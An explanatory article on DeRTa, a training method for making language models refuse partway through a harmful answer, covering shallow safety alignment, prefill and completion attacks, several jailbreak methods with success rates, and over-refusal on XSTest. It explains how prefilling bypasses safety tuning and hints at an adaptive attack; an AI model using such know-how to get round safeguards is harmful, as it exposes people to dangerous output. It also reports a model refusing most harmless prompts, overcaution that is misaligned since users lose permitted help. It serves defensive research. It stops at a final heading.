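# DeRTa: training language models to refuse partway through a response

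## Why do safety-tuned models rarely refuse once they have begun to answer?

DeRTa (Decoupled Refusal Training) fine-tunes a language model so that it can stop a harmful answer and refuse at any point, not only in its opening words. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) described it in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, which they first posted in July 2024 and presented a year later at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Most of the team worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and at Tencent AI Lab.

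### How safety tuning works

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and the reply so far, then picks one token and appends it. The opening of a reply therefore affects everything after it, and does so in the same way whether the model wrote that opening or someone else inserted it.

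Training on large amounts of text yields a model that will continue almost anything, harmful material included. Developers then apply safety tuning: they fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with safe replies. For a request q and a safe reply r of n tokens, the standard loss is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ log P(rᵢ | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

averaged over all the pairs, where θ stands for the model's weights. Lowering this loss raises the probability of each token of the safe reply, a procedure known as maximum likelihood estimation (MLE).

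The sum runs over the whole reply, but the context differs between the first position and the rest. At the first position, the context contains only the harmful request, and training must shift probability away from a compliant opening and towards something like "I cannot". At every later position, the context already contains the start of a refusal, and the loss trains the model to continue it. No term in the sum trains the model to refuse after the first words of a harmful answer. Once it has begun such an answer, the model therefore follows what it learned from ordinary text, where a passage that has started to give instructions usually goes on giving them.

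Attackers exploit this gap. Many jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a safety-tuned model comply with a harmful request, work by coaxing out a compliant opening. Prefilling is a more direct method in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) can do this. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of prefill across 50 such models and obtained harmful responses from all of them.

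### Refusal position bias

Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to the tuning data. Phrases such as "Sorry" and "I apologize" appear within the first few tokens of the safe replies used for tuning, and models tuned on those replies also refuse at the start. The researchers call this refusal position bias.

To check whether finished models refuse mainly at the start of a response, the DeRTa researchers took 800 queries from their attack tests and recorded where refusal tokens appeared in the responses of two Meta models. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced 480 responses containing a refusal token, and in 478 of them the token came within the first five. For LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, the figure was 441 of 443. When the models got past the fifth token without refusing, they refused later less than one percent of the time (2 of 322 responses for the smaller model and 2 of 359 for the larger).

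Those rates are not failure rates, since some of the responses were probably garbled or off-topic and contained nothing to refuse. A count of outputs also can't establish that the tuning data caused the pattern. The paper's "vanilla" baseline is closer to a controlled case, because it was tuned for the study from a raw LLaMA3-70B with the standard loss. About 20 percent of the refusal tokens in its safe responses appeared somewhere other than the start. The figures are not exactly comparable, because "the start" and "the first five tokens" are different cut-offs. Still, the bias looks like a strong tendency that varies with the tuning recipe.

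Yuan and colleagues identify two weaknesses in refusing only at the start of a response. One is a lack of information, because the model has to decide from the request alone. Their example is an attack that asks the model to complete a piece of code, where the harmful question emerges only after the model has written part of the program. There is little to object to at the first token, and by the time the harm is clear, the response is well past the point where the model learned to refuse. None of the baseline methods they tested refused at that point.

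The other weakness remains even when the request is openly harmful. The model has not learned how to stop once a reply has begun with something other than a refusal, whether because of a disguised request, a prefill or chance in sampling. Yuan and colleagues suggest that tuned models learn to use position as a cue, so they refuse at the first token but continue the same harmful content at the fiftieth.

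Measurements differ on whether a model's internal states still distinguish harmful from harmless cases as the answer unfolds. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, trained to tell harmful requests from safe ones before the reply begins. Its accuracy dropped quickly once a compliant prefix was in place and then stayed only slightly above chance. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. It inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through a reply and read the internal states at those tokens. Harmful and harmless cases became easier to separate deeper into the reply.

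The two findings may be compatible. A probe fitted at the start of a response can fail later simply because the model encodes the same distinction differently by then. *Any-Depth Alignment* also found the signal concentrated in the inserted tokens and much weaker in the ordinary words of the answer. If that is right, the information is often present but has little influence on the next word. The lack of a habit of stopping would then be a bigger problem than a lack of information, at least for obviously harmful requests.

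### Shallow safety alignment

A month before the first version of the DeRTa paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind described the same weakness in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024; published at ICLR 2025). They call it "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens.

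Qi and colleagues' first piece of evidence comes from models with no safety training. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 68.6 percent of the time. When they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. So a base model can already continue a refusal. Safety training can get nearly all the available reward by making that opening likely, without changing how the model continues from there, and the researchers argue that current training takes this shortcut.

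The second piece of evidence measures the change directly. The experimenters took a harmful request x with a ready-made harmful answer y, and at each position k compared the next-token predictions of the tuned model and its base model:

KL( P_tuned(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. So once a harmful answer is under way, the tuned model's predictions are much closer to those of a model without safety training.

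A small piece of arithmetic shows why ordinary testing can miss this. The probability of a complete harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

In the extreme case, training drives the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one, so the product is zero and the model passes any test that only sends it requests. Prefilling supplies h₁, which removes the first factor and leaves only the second. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered the requests without prefilling, but it gave harmful output in 42.1 percent of cases after five prefilled tokens and in 57.0 percent after forty. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens, as one would expect if the protection covers only the start of the response.

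Qi and colleagues trace several other attacks to the same cause. Some jailbreaks add a string of characters to the request, usually optimised to make the model begin with a compliant phrase. Repeated random sampling eventually produces an opening that isn't a refusal. Malicious fine-tuning also fits this explanation. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's predictions had changed most at the first few positions, and its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that yield a response judged harmful) had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

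They also pointed out in 2024 that Anthropic let users of its Claude models prefill responses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), however, Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February, does not support prefilling, and a prefilled request can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October. This restriction keeps users of a hosted model from writing its first words, but it doesn't change the model's trained tendency to continue an answer it has begun. Developers of open-weight models cannot impose the restriction.

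### Where the shallowness comes from

Qi and colleagues explain the shortcut much as Yuan and colleagues do, but they also consider reinforcement learning. People who write example replies do not write half a harmful answer and then a refusal, so supervised data contain no examples of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on replies the model generates. A model that already opens with a refusal almost every time rarely generates a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

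Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), look for the cause in how training works instead. Training adjusts the weights along a gradient, and they argue that the gradient from each token's loss is weaker the later the token appears in the reply. One reason they give is that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency behind them, while the signal from later tokens is diluted across a long context. The other is that early tokens feed into every later prediction, so the parameters that govern them receive contributions from many terms of the loss. On this view, the signal becomes too weak for safety training to fully change the later part of the reply.

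Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B agree with the pattern Qi and colleagues found, with the KL divergence between the tuned and base models starting at about 1.8 and falling to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. They add a finer measure, the number of "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the base model rates as more probable than the tuned model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 of these at the earliest positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation and formatting. These counts are hard to interpret as a sign of unfinished training. Because probabilities sum to one, some tokens must be more likely under the base model wherever the two models differ, and the counts are highest at the positions that training changed most.

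An intervention by the same group is more persuasive. At every step of generation, they penalised tokens the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models. The success rate of a four-token prefill on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, while most scores on general benchmarks moved by a point or two. Safety tuning had evidently left some trace at later positions, but it was too faint to change the output until the intervention amplified it. This supports the word "incomplete", but it does not show that decaying gradients are the reason, because the experiment compares finished models and does not follow the training. The general argument is also too broad, since it would apply to any training on long texts, yet language models learn to write the later parts of long texts well.

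A more specific version avoids that objection. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict how it continues. Training on a token that the model already expects changes the model little. If the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the squared size of the derivative that carries the training signal back from the probabilities is less than 2ε, which approaches zero as the prediction approaches certainty. Updates therefore concentrate on the few tokens that start the refusal. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token climbed steeply after the opening but levelled off at around one half. With ε at one half, the bound doesn't rule out large updates. The measured probability is an average, which can include many near-certain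 tokens and a few uncertain ones, so the mechanism may well operate, but the theorem describes an idealised case.

Yuan and colleagues (in the DeRTa paper), Qi and colleagues, and Bach and colleagues all agree that safety tuning controls how a reply begins but has little effect on a harmful reply already in progress. Yuan and colleagues measure this by tracking refusal words in the data and in the output, while the other two groups compare whole probability distributions. If a model drifted towards vaguer, less useful answers without ever apologising, only the comparison of distributions would detect the change.

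The larger disagreement is over the cause, which matters for the remedy. The late positions in ordinary safety data all lie inside refusals, so a model could learn every one of them perfectly without seeing a harmful answer that it ought to abandon. This suggests that the gradient at late positions is not the only cause, and that strengthening the training signal there would not be enough. It supports the data-based explanation, as does an experiment in which Qi and colleagues made a model far more resistant to prefilling by adding examples that turn from a harmful opening to a refusal, with the same kind of loss as before.

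It is less clear how far the protection from such examples extends. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of an ongoing refusal, and two safety-tuned models then produced harmful text more than 75 percent of the time. Neither a safe start nor a long refusal protected them, so Lyu and colleagues consider depth an incomplete description of what is missing. Yuan and colleagues had made a related argument in 2024, that one switch from harm to refusal per training example is too few. DeRTa therefore adds an objective that trains the switch at every position of a harmful answer.

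## How does DeRTa train a model to stop partway?

DeRTa changes the training data and the loss, but not the model's architecture or the way the finished model generates text. No separate classifier checks the output, so any new ability to stop has to come from the weights. Answering a request takes no more computation than before.

Each item of safety data consists of a harmful request q, a safe reply r, and a harmful reply h to the same request. Standard safety tuning would use only q and r, but DeRTa also uses h in two ways.

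### A refusal after a harmful opening

Yuan and colleagues call the first part of the method "MLE with Harmful Response Prefix". For each triple they draw a random whole number k between zero and the length of h, then insert the first k tokens of h between the request and the safe reply. The loss is

L₁(θ) = − log P(r | q, h₁, …, hₖ)

This is the standard safety-tuning loss with the first k tokens of a harmful answer placed before the reply. When k is 0, the two losses are identical. When k is 40, the model learns to refuse after forty tokens of a harmful answer. The harmful answer can be cut off at any point. In one sample from the code released with *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, it stops two words into a list item and the apology starts there.

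DeRTa uses the tokens of the harmful prefix h in this loss only as context, never as targets. It excludes them as targets because the model would otherwise also learn to write the harmful opening, and might come to produce harmful advice followed by an apology.

They also expect the added context to help the model recognize harm. They concede that no such prefix is present when people use the model, and assume that what the model learned still applies. The concession seems too broad, because once a model has begun a harmful answer, that partial answer is such a prefix.

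### "Sorry" at every position

Each triple gives the first part only one switch from harm to refusal, at whichever point the random cut falls. The second part, reinforced transition optimization (RTO), trains the switch at every position of the harmful reply:

L₂(θ) = − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to the length of h

At t = 1 the context is the request alone, so the model learns to refuse immediately. At t = 2 the context also includes the first harmful token, and so on through the reply. Averaged over the triples (written E), the full loss is

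L(θ) = − E[ log P(r | q, h₁, …, hₖ) ] − E[ Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁) ]

The sum needs little extra computation because a language model in training already predicts the next token at every position in a single pass. Normally the target at each position is the token that comes next in the text. The released code for the larger models keeps the harmful reply as input but replaces every target with the same "sorry" token. This includes the marker that ends the reply, so the model learns to apologize after a complete harmful answer instead of stopping.

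RTO trains only the first word of a refusal. Its contexts never contain "sorry", so it doesn't teach the model to repeat the word. The model learns what should follow "sorry" from the safe replies in the first part. The two parts can train slightly different openings, since one safe reply in the repository begins with "I'm sorry", while RTO would have the model start with "sorry".

As in the first part, no term rewards the model for predicting a harmful token, and RTO makes such tokens less likely. The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The derivative of −log P("sorry") with respect to the score of "sorry" is P("sorry") − 1, and with respect to the score of any other token j it is P(j). A training step moves each score against its derivative, so it raises the score of "sorry" and lowers every other score in proportion to that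 token's current probability. If the model is about to continue with harmful instructions, the next token of those instructions has the highest probability, so its score is reduced the most.

The model is not trained to predict the harmful tokens, but they still affect the update as context, because the training signal passes back through the model's processing of them. This is how the model learns to react to a harmful passage. Yuan and colleagues' statement that harmful tokens receive no gradient is therefore true only of the tokens as targets.

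The word "reinforced" in RTO's name refers to repeated practice at switching to a refusal, not to reinforcement learning. RTO is supervised training on fixed texts, with no reward and no replies sampled from the model. The code computes it with the ordinary cross-entropy loss used for the rest of the data.

### A worked example

Suppose the harmful reply begins "To rob a bank", with one token per word, and the model's probability for "sorry" falls as the reply goes on. The probabilities below are invented, and the losses use natural logarithms.

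| Position | Harmful text so far | P("sorry") | Loss | Upward push on the score of "sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 2 | To | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 3 | To rob | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 4 | To rob a | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

The RTO loss for these four positions is 0.69 + 2.30 + 4.61 + 6.91 = 14.51. Nearly half of it comes from the last position, where the model is least likely to stop. The push on the score varies less across positions because it cannot exceed one, but it is still about twice as strong at the later positions as at the first.

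A two-token harmful prefix would train only the switch at position 3, with a loss of 4.61 if the safe reply opens with "sorry". The rest of the safe reply would also add to the loss, though most of its terms would probably be small. Positions 2 and 4 would get no direct training from that example. They might still improve, because all positions share the same weights and other triples would be cut at other positions, but RTO doesn't depend on either effect.

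If the model samples its tokens at random, even a modest chance of stopping at each one adds up. With a 5 percent chance of "sorry" at each of 100 tokens, the model would get through all 100 without saying it only 0.6 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, a 5 percent chance would matter only if every other token were less likely. Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding in their tests, so RTO had to make "sorry" the most probable token at some point in the answer.

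### What is new compared with RecAug and DPO

The first part of DeRTa closely resembles the data augmentation of Qi and colleagues, which the DeRTa paper calls RecAug. Both use the same kind of triple and train only on the safe reply that follows a harmful prefix. The main difference in the data is the prefix length, k. In RecAug, k is zero half the time and otherwise drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. In DeRTa, k can be anything up to the full length of the harmful reply, so an empty prefix is rare. If every length is equally likely, a 150-token reply gets an empty prefix about once in 151 draws. RTO makes up for this because its first term trains an immediate refusal on every triple.

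The rest of the training setup differs more. Qi and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already safety-tuned, and used only 256 triples. They mixed these with harmless requests and the model's own earlier answers to them, to change its ordinary behavior as little as possible. Their loss gives the safety examples a weight of 0.2 and the harmless ones 0.8, while DeRTa's formula has no such weights.

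In their comparison of methods, Yuan and colleagues seem to have treated the first part of DeRTa as RecAug. The six attack scores they report for the RecAug baseline are identical to those for the harmful prefix without RTO, which suggests that both sets come from the same trained model. RTO is therefore the new element. If the harmful replies averaged 150 tokens, each pass over 3,000 triples would include 3,000 switches from the first part and 450,000 from RTO. Those 450,000 would not be independent examples, because neighboring positions share almost all their text.

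Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues, also learns from harmful replies but compares whole replies. Here r is the preferred reply and h the rejected one:

L_DPO(θ) = − log σ( β [ log( P(r | q) / P_ref(r | q) ) − log( P(h | q) / P_ref(h | q) ) ] )

P_ref is the probability under a copy of the model frozen before this training, β is a constant that scales the comparison, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the model comes to favor the safe reply over the harmful one by a wider margin than the frozen copy does.

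DPO directly lowers the probability of harmful tokens at every position, but it never shows the model a harmful opening followed by a refusal. It also doesn't specify which tokens should create the margin between the safe and harmful responses. Training can therefore still widen the margin mostly by making the first harmful token very unlikely, which is the shortcut behind shallow safety alignment. As the margin grows, the training signal shrinks at every position, even where little has changed. RTO has a separate target at each position, so a low loss at the first position doesn't reduce the loss at later ones.

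Yuan and colleagues used DPO to test whether exposure to harmful replies would be enough without this position-by-position training. They trained a model with standard safety tuning for one more epoch (a full pass through the data), using the safe replies as preferred answers and the harmful replies as rejected ones. DPO also needs pairs for harmless requests, so they used the original answers as preferred and those of a much smaller model, Qwen1.5-chat-0.5B, as rejected. The comparison therefore also varies the training on harmless requests, not just the treatment of harmful replies.

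### The training data

Most of the training data is unrelated to refusal. It includes 60,000 examples from Evol-Instruct, a collection of instructions and helpful answers, and the model trains on those answers with the standard loss. The researchers first used ChatGPT and a search for phrases such as "as an AI" to filter out refusals and similar material.

These examples are needed to balance RTO. With RTO alone, a model could reach a low loss by predicting "sorry" after any text. The helpful examples penalize that, because their targets are the ordinary next words of harmless answers. The balance has to be precise if the model samples its words, because a 0.1 percent chance of "sorry" at each token would interrupt about 39 percent of harmless 500-token answers. The helpful examples contain complete answers to harmless requests, so they teach the model to continue such answers as well as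 start them.

The safety data come from 3,000 harmful requests in BeaverTails, a public dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe replies. To obtain harmful replies, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on 330 harmful question-and-answer pairs until it complied, and had it answer the requests. GPT-3.5 then corrected the grammar, varied the vocabulary and removed any safety warnings. Each model therefore learned to stop partway through harmful replies that other models had written and edited, which may differ from those it would produce itself under attack.

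DeRTa uses each triple in two ways, so the researchers count each one as two training examples. To match that count, they gave the vanilla baseline 6,000 pairs of harmful requests and safe replies. The baseline's data has twice as many different requests as DeRTa's, but no harmful replies.

### Training settings

The main experiments started from models without instruction tuning. For the two smaller models, the team updated all the weights. For the larger ones, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. All runs had a batch size of 128 and lasted two epochs, or roughly 1,000 update steps. Training LLaMA3-70B took about 100 GPU hours.

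| Setting | Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B | Mistral 8×7B and LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Full tuning | LoRA, rank 96 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 1,024 | 512 |
| Reported dropout for "sorry" | 95% | 0% |

The team also applied DeRTa to a model that Meta had already tuned for safety. According to the model card for *lora_Meta-Llama-3-70B_derta*, they started from LLaMA3-70B-Instruct and trained it for 100 steps. That comes to 12,800 examples, about a fifth of one pass through the data.

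The 512-token maximum for large models covers the request and the reply together, so RTO cannot directly train them to stop beyond that point. The limit may be lower in practice if the harmful replies are short, and one in the repository's samples is about ninety words long. To stop later, the model would have to apply what it learned from shorter texts.

The dropout setting is the least clear part of the recipe. The appendix to *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports a 95 percent dropout rate for the "sorry" token in full tuning and zero with LoRA, but doesn't explain what is dropped or why the rates differ. The repository's instructions for full tuning call a script with "drop_5_percent" in its name, which doesn't clarify either point. The published LoRA code puts a "sorry" target at every position of the harmful reply, as the formula requires. Neither the paper nor the repository's documentation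 confirms how many of those targets were kept in training the smaller models.

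## How well did DeRTa resist jailbreaks in its authors' tests, and at what cost?

Yuan and colleagues tested DeRTa with 200 harmful questions, half from the Do-Not-Answer dataset and half from HarmBench. Neither dataset was a source of the training requests. They asked each model the questions using six kinds of jailbreak and judged the responses by hand. Two of the attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, need a lot of computation, so the team used only 50 questions for those.

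### The six attacks

Four of the attacks require only sending the model a prompt. CodeAttack presents the harmful question as a programming exercise, and the model pieces the question together and answers it while completing the code. PAIR uses a second language model (here GPT-3.5) to reword the request over several rounds so that it looks harmless. For JailbreakChat, the team collected 50 popular role-play prompts from a website of that name and combined each question with one at random. SelfCipher pairs role-play with five sample exchanges in which an assistant gives harmful answers.

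The other two attacks are white-box, meaning they need more access to the model than a chat window gives. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve jailbreak prompts against the target model. CompletingAttack, which the team invented, removes the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's and rephrases the question as a statement, so the model receives a text to continue instead of a request to answer. This is similar to prefilling, and before DeRTa training it worked at least 90 percent of the time on all three large models.

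### Attack success rates

The table gives the percentage of questions for which each attack produced a harmful response. The averages count all six attacks equally.

| Attack | Mistral 8×7B, vanilla | Mistral 8×7B, DeRTa | LLaMA3-70B, vanilla | LLaMA3-70B, DeRTa | LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, as released | LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 67.0 | 32.0 | 86.0 | 21.5 | 80.5 | 5.5 |
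| PAIR | 84.0 | 34.0 | 76.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 2.0 |
| JailbreakChat | 42.5 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| SelfCipher | 90.5 | 0.5 | 51.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CompletingAttack | 94.5 | 4.5 | 95.0 | 4.0 | 90.0 | 5.5 |
| AutoDAN | 84.0 | 2.0 | 74.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 77.1 | 12.6 | 70.6 | 8.8 | 34.9 | 2.2 |

Yuan and colleagues report a larger improvement for Mistral 8×7B, whose average attack success rate fell from 79.1 to 8.7 percent. That average leaves out CodeAttack, where this model had its second-weakest result, while the LLaMA averages in their text include it.

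Meta's safety training had already made LLaMA3-70B-Instruct almost immune to three of the attacks. Nearly all of DeRTa's gain on that model therefore comes from the other three, mainly CodeAttack and CompletingAttack, where the released model failed at least 80 percent of the time. CodeAttack also succeeded against GPT-4 82.5 percent of the time.

PAIR was the hardest attack to stop on the two large models that had no instruction tuning before the study. It still succeeded 24 percent of the time on LLaMA3-70B, 34 percent on Mistral 8×7B and 44 percent on the smaller Mistral-7B. PAIR may be hard to stop because it disguises the request, so the answer may never contain a passage that looks like the harmful replies used in training. These rates are imprecise because they are based on only 50 questions. The 24 percent rate, for example, is 12 responses, with a 95 percent confidence interval of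 about 14 to 37 percent.

The other small model, LLaMA3-8B, improved by a similar amount. Without CodeAttack, its average fell from 57.3 to 9.6 percent, and Mistral-7B's fell from 55.2 to 15.9 percent. Small models can look safer than they are on such tests, because a model that misreads an attack can't answer the hidden question. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* noted in its July 2024 version that these models struggle to understand complicated attacks such as CodeAttack and SelfCipher.

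### Which part of the training does the work

The team trained LLaMA3-70B with each of DeRTa's two parts alone. They also compared DeRTa with DPO, RecAug, GoalPriority and SoFA. The last two train a model to prioritize some instructions over others, so that a developer's safety prompt can override a user's request.

| Training of LLaMA3-70B | CodeAttack | PAIR | JailbreakChat | SelfCipher | CompletingAttack | AutoDAN | Average |
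|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 86.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 | 51.5 | 95.0 | 74.0 | 70.6 |
| GoalPriority | 82.5 | 82.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 91.0 | 60.0 | 64.9 |
| DPO | 87.5 | 72.0 | 39.5 | 17.5 | 85.0 | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| Harmful prefix alone, or RecAug | 88.0 | 78.0 | 35.5 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 47.3 |
| SoFA | 73.0 | 62.0 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 40.3 |
| RTO alone | 28.0 | 36.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
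| DeRTa (both parts) | 21.5 | 24.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

Training with the harmful prefix alone cut CompletingAttack's success rate from 95 to 25 percent. The prefix should help most against this attack, since the model has to break off from harmful prose like the prose it saw in training. The prefix alone had no effect on CodeAttack's success rate. RTO alone brought that rate down to 28 percent, and adding the prefix lowered it to 21.5 percent. Since RecAug amounts to the prefix alone, DeRTa's advantage over RecAug comes from RTO.

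The amount of ordinary safety data made little difference. In the July 2024 version, a vanilla model trained on 3,000 safety pairs had an average attack success rate of 72.5 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for one trained on 6,000.

SoFA matched DeRTa on SelfCipher and did better on AutoDAN by one response out of 50. It had almost no effect on CompletingAttack, possibly because that attack strips out the conversation's structure and, with it, the cues the model uses to determine which instruction ranks higher.

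Yuan and colleagues attribute the prefix's failure on CodeAttack to the attack falling outside the training distribution. This can't be the whole explanation, because RTO trains on the same harmful replies and generalizes to code. RTO might do better because it trains many more switches to a refusal, or because it lowers the probability of the harmful continuation at every position. DPO also lowers the probability of harmful tokens but left CodeAttack's success rate at 87.5 percent, which is some evidence against the second explanation. However, DPO may act mainly on the first few tokens.

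### How late the refusals come

DeRTa is meant to teach models to refuse even well into a response, so the team recorded where words such as "sorry" appeared in responses they judged safe. In models trained with either or both parts of DeRTa, 50 to 55 percent of refusal tokens came after the start of the response, compared with about 20 percent for the vanilla model.

Refusals came latest in the responses of models trained with RTO, where 22.3 percent of responses had the refusal after the 30th token. For the prefix-only model, the July 2024 version of *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports that 50.7 percent of refusals came at the very start and 42.9 percent between tokens 6 and 30, so at most 6.4 percent came later. RTO therefore allowed the model to refuse further into a response, as expected from its design.

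A late refusal can still come before any harmful text. In the paper's CodeAttack example, the DeRTa model first copies out ordinary program code, then writes an apology where the first harmful step would go.

### Do partial answers count as safe?

The judging rules could favor a method that stops partway. A response counted as unsafe only if it addressed the harmful question and gave specific information that someone could use to carry out the harm. Adding a disclaimer or refusal didn't make such a response safe. But a response with partial information counted as "not unsafe" if the user couldn't complete the harmful task with it, so a model that gave two of five steps and then apologized might pass.

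The conference version of the paper addresses this concern with a stricter score that counts any harmful step or piece of information as a failure. DeRTa's average failure rate on LLaMA3-70B rose only from 8.8 to 9.5 percent. CompletingAttack rose from 4.0 to 6.0 percent, and JailbreakChat and CodeAttack each rose by one percentage point, for a total of eight additional failures across the three attacks.

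Only two more JailbreakChat responses fail under the stricter score, which seems to conflict with a count in the July 2024 version. The vanilla LLaMA3-70B failed on 82 of the 200 JailbreakChat questions, and DeRTa refused 79 of those. In 41 of the 79, according to the researchers, the model began to produce harmful content and then stopped. The researchers probably counted bare agreement as "harmful content", while the stricter score treats an agreement followed by an apology as fully safe. In the example they print, the model agrees to help open a fake bank account and apologizes in the next sentence, without giving any instructions.

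Most of the late refusals seem to come before the model has written anything dangerous. This makes the result more reassuring, but it also limits what the tests show, because they contain few cases in which a model has to stop several steps into detailed harmful instructions.

### Languages, sampling and an adaptive attack

Because RTO relies heavily on the word "sorry", Yuan and colleagues tested whether the protection depends on English. They used 200 crime-related prompts from the XSafety dataset in each of English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 1 to 3 percent across the languages, although the safety training was entirely in English. The chart has no vanilla baseline, so it is unclear how much of this is due to DeRTa and how much to prompts that an ordinary safety-tuned model would also refuse.

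They also varied how the model picks its tokens, since the main tests used greedy decoding. CompletingAttack's success rate stayed between 2 and 4 percent across a range of sampling settings, and SelfCipher's never exceeded 0.5 percent. CompletingAttack succeeded most often under greedy decoding, where the model says "sorry" only if it is the most likely next token, so small chances of it cannot add up over a response. But DeRTa already resisted both attacks well. Testing PAIR or CodeAttack would have been more informative, because more of the responses to those attacks were near the line between refusing and complying.

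The researchers tried one adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed with the defense in mind. They prefilled the reply with an apology followed by a promise to answer anyway, and the model stayed safe on every question. The test is fairly weak because it used a single fixed wording, and that wording described the request as harmful, which may have prompted the refusal. An attacker who knew about RTO could search for an opening that keeps the probability of "sorry" low. The researchers accept that DeRTa does not eliminate the risk from adaptive attacks. They tested only single-turn conversations.

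### The cost in helpfulness

The team measured helpfulness on 500 examples each from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions). DeRTa barely changed the average score of the two large models without earlier instruction tuning. Mistral 8×7B went from 70.0 to 70.3, and LLaMA3-70B went from 81.9 to 81.4.

LLaMA3-70B-Instruct's scores fell more, from 91.6 to 89.0 on GSM8K, from 78.4 to 77.6 on MMLU and from 97.8 to 94.3 on AlpacaEval.

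DeRTa hurts performance most on harmless questions that sound dangerous, and none of these benchmarks focuses on them. XSTest was designed to test such questions. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes it as having 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse. A typical safe prompt asks how to kill a Python program.

| Training of LLaMA3-70B | Average attack success rate (%) | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) |
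|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 70.6 | 18.8 |
| DeRTa | 8.8 | 64.0 |
| DeRTa plus 200 XSTest prompts | 13.2 | 18.0 |

DeRTa made the model refuse nearly two thirds of these harmless questions. The abstract says the method improves safety "without compromising performance", which is true of the three general benchmarks but not of this one. The researchers list over-refusal among the limitations.

For comparison, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models refuse between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of XSTest's safe prompts. The comparison is unfair to a research method, because those models come from companies with far more training data, but it shows how far 64 percent is from what users now expect. Other defenses have also had trouble with XSTest. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that one of them, Self-Defend, made a Gemma model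 fully refuse more than half of the safe prompts.

The repair with 200 XSTest prompts is less convincing than it looks in the table, because the team trained on part of XSTest and tested on the rest, and prompts in the same set closely resemble one another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes its own XSTest results as "in-distribution" for the same reason. The test set may also have been very small. If all 200 training prompts came from the safe prompts, only 50 safe prompts were left for testing. The 18 percent refusal rate would then be nine refusals, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 31 percent.

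The repair also made the model less safe. Attack success rose from 8.8 to 13.2 percent, a relative increase of 50 percent, though Yuan and colleagues call the loss minor. The result still supports their advice to include borderline harmless requests in safety training, as Meta did for LLaMA 3. It does not show how well 200 such examples would work on unfamiliar borderline questions, and even recent models do badly on newer tests. On one called FalseReject, the models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* refused 15.2 to 45.2 percent of harmless prompts.

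### Why over-refusal arises

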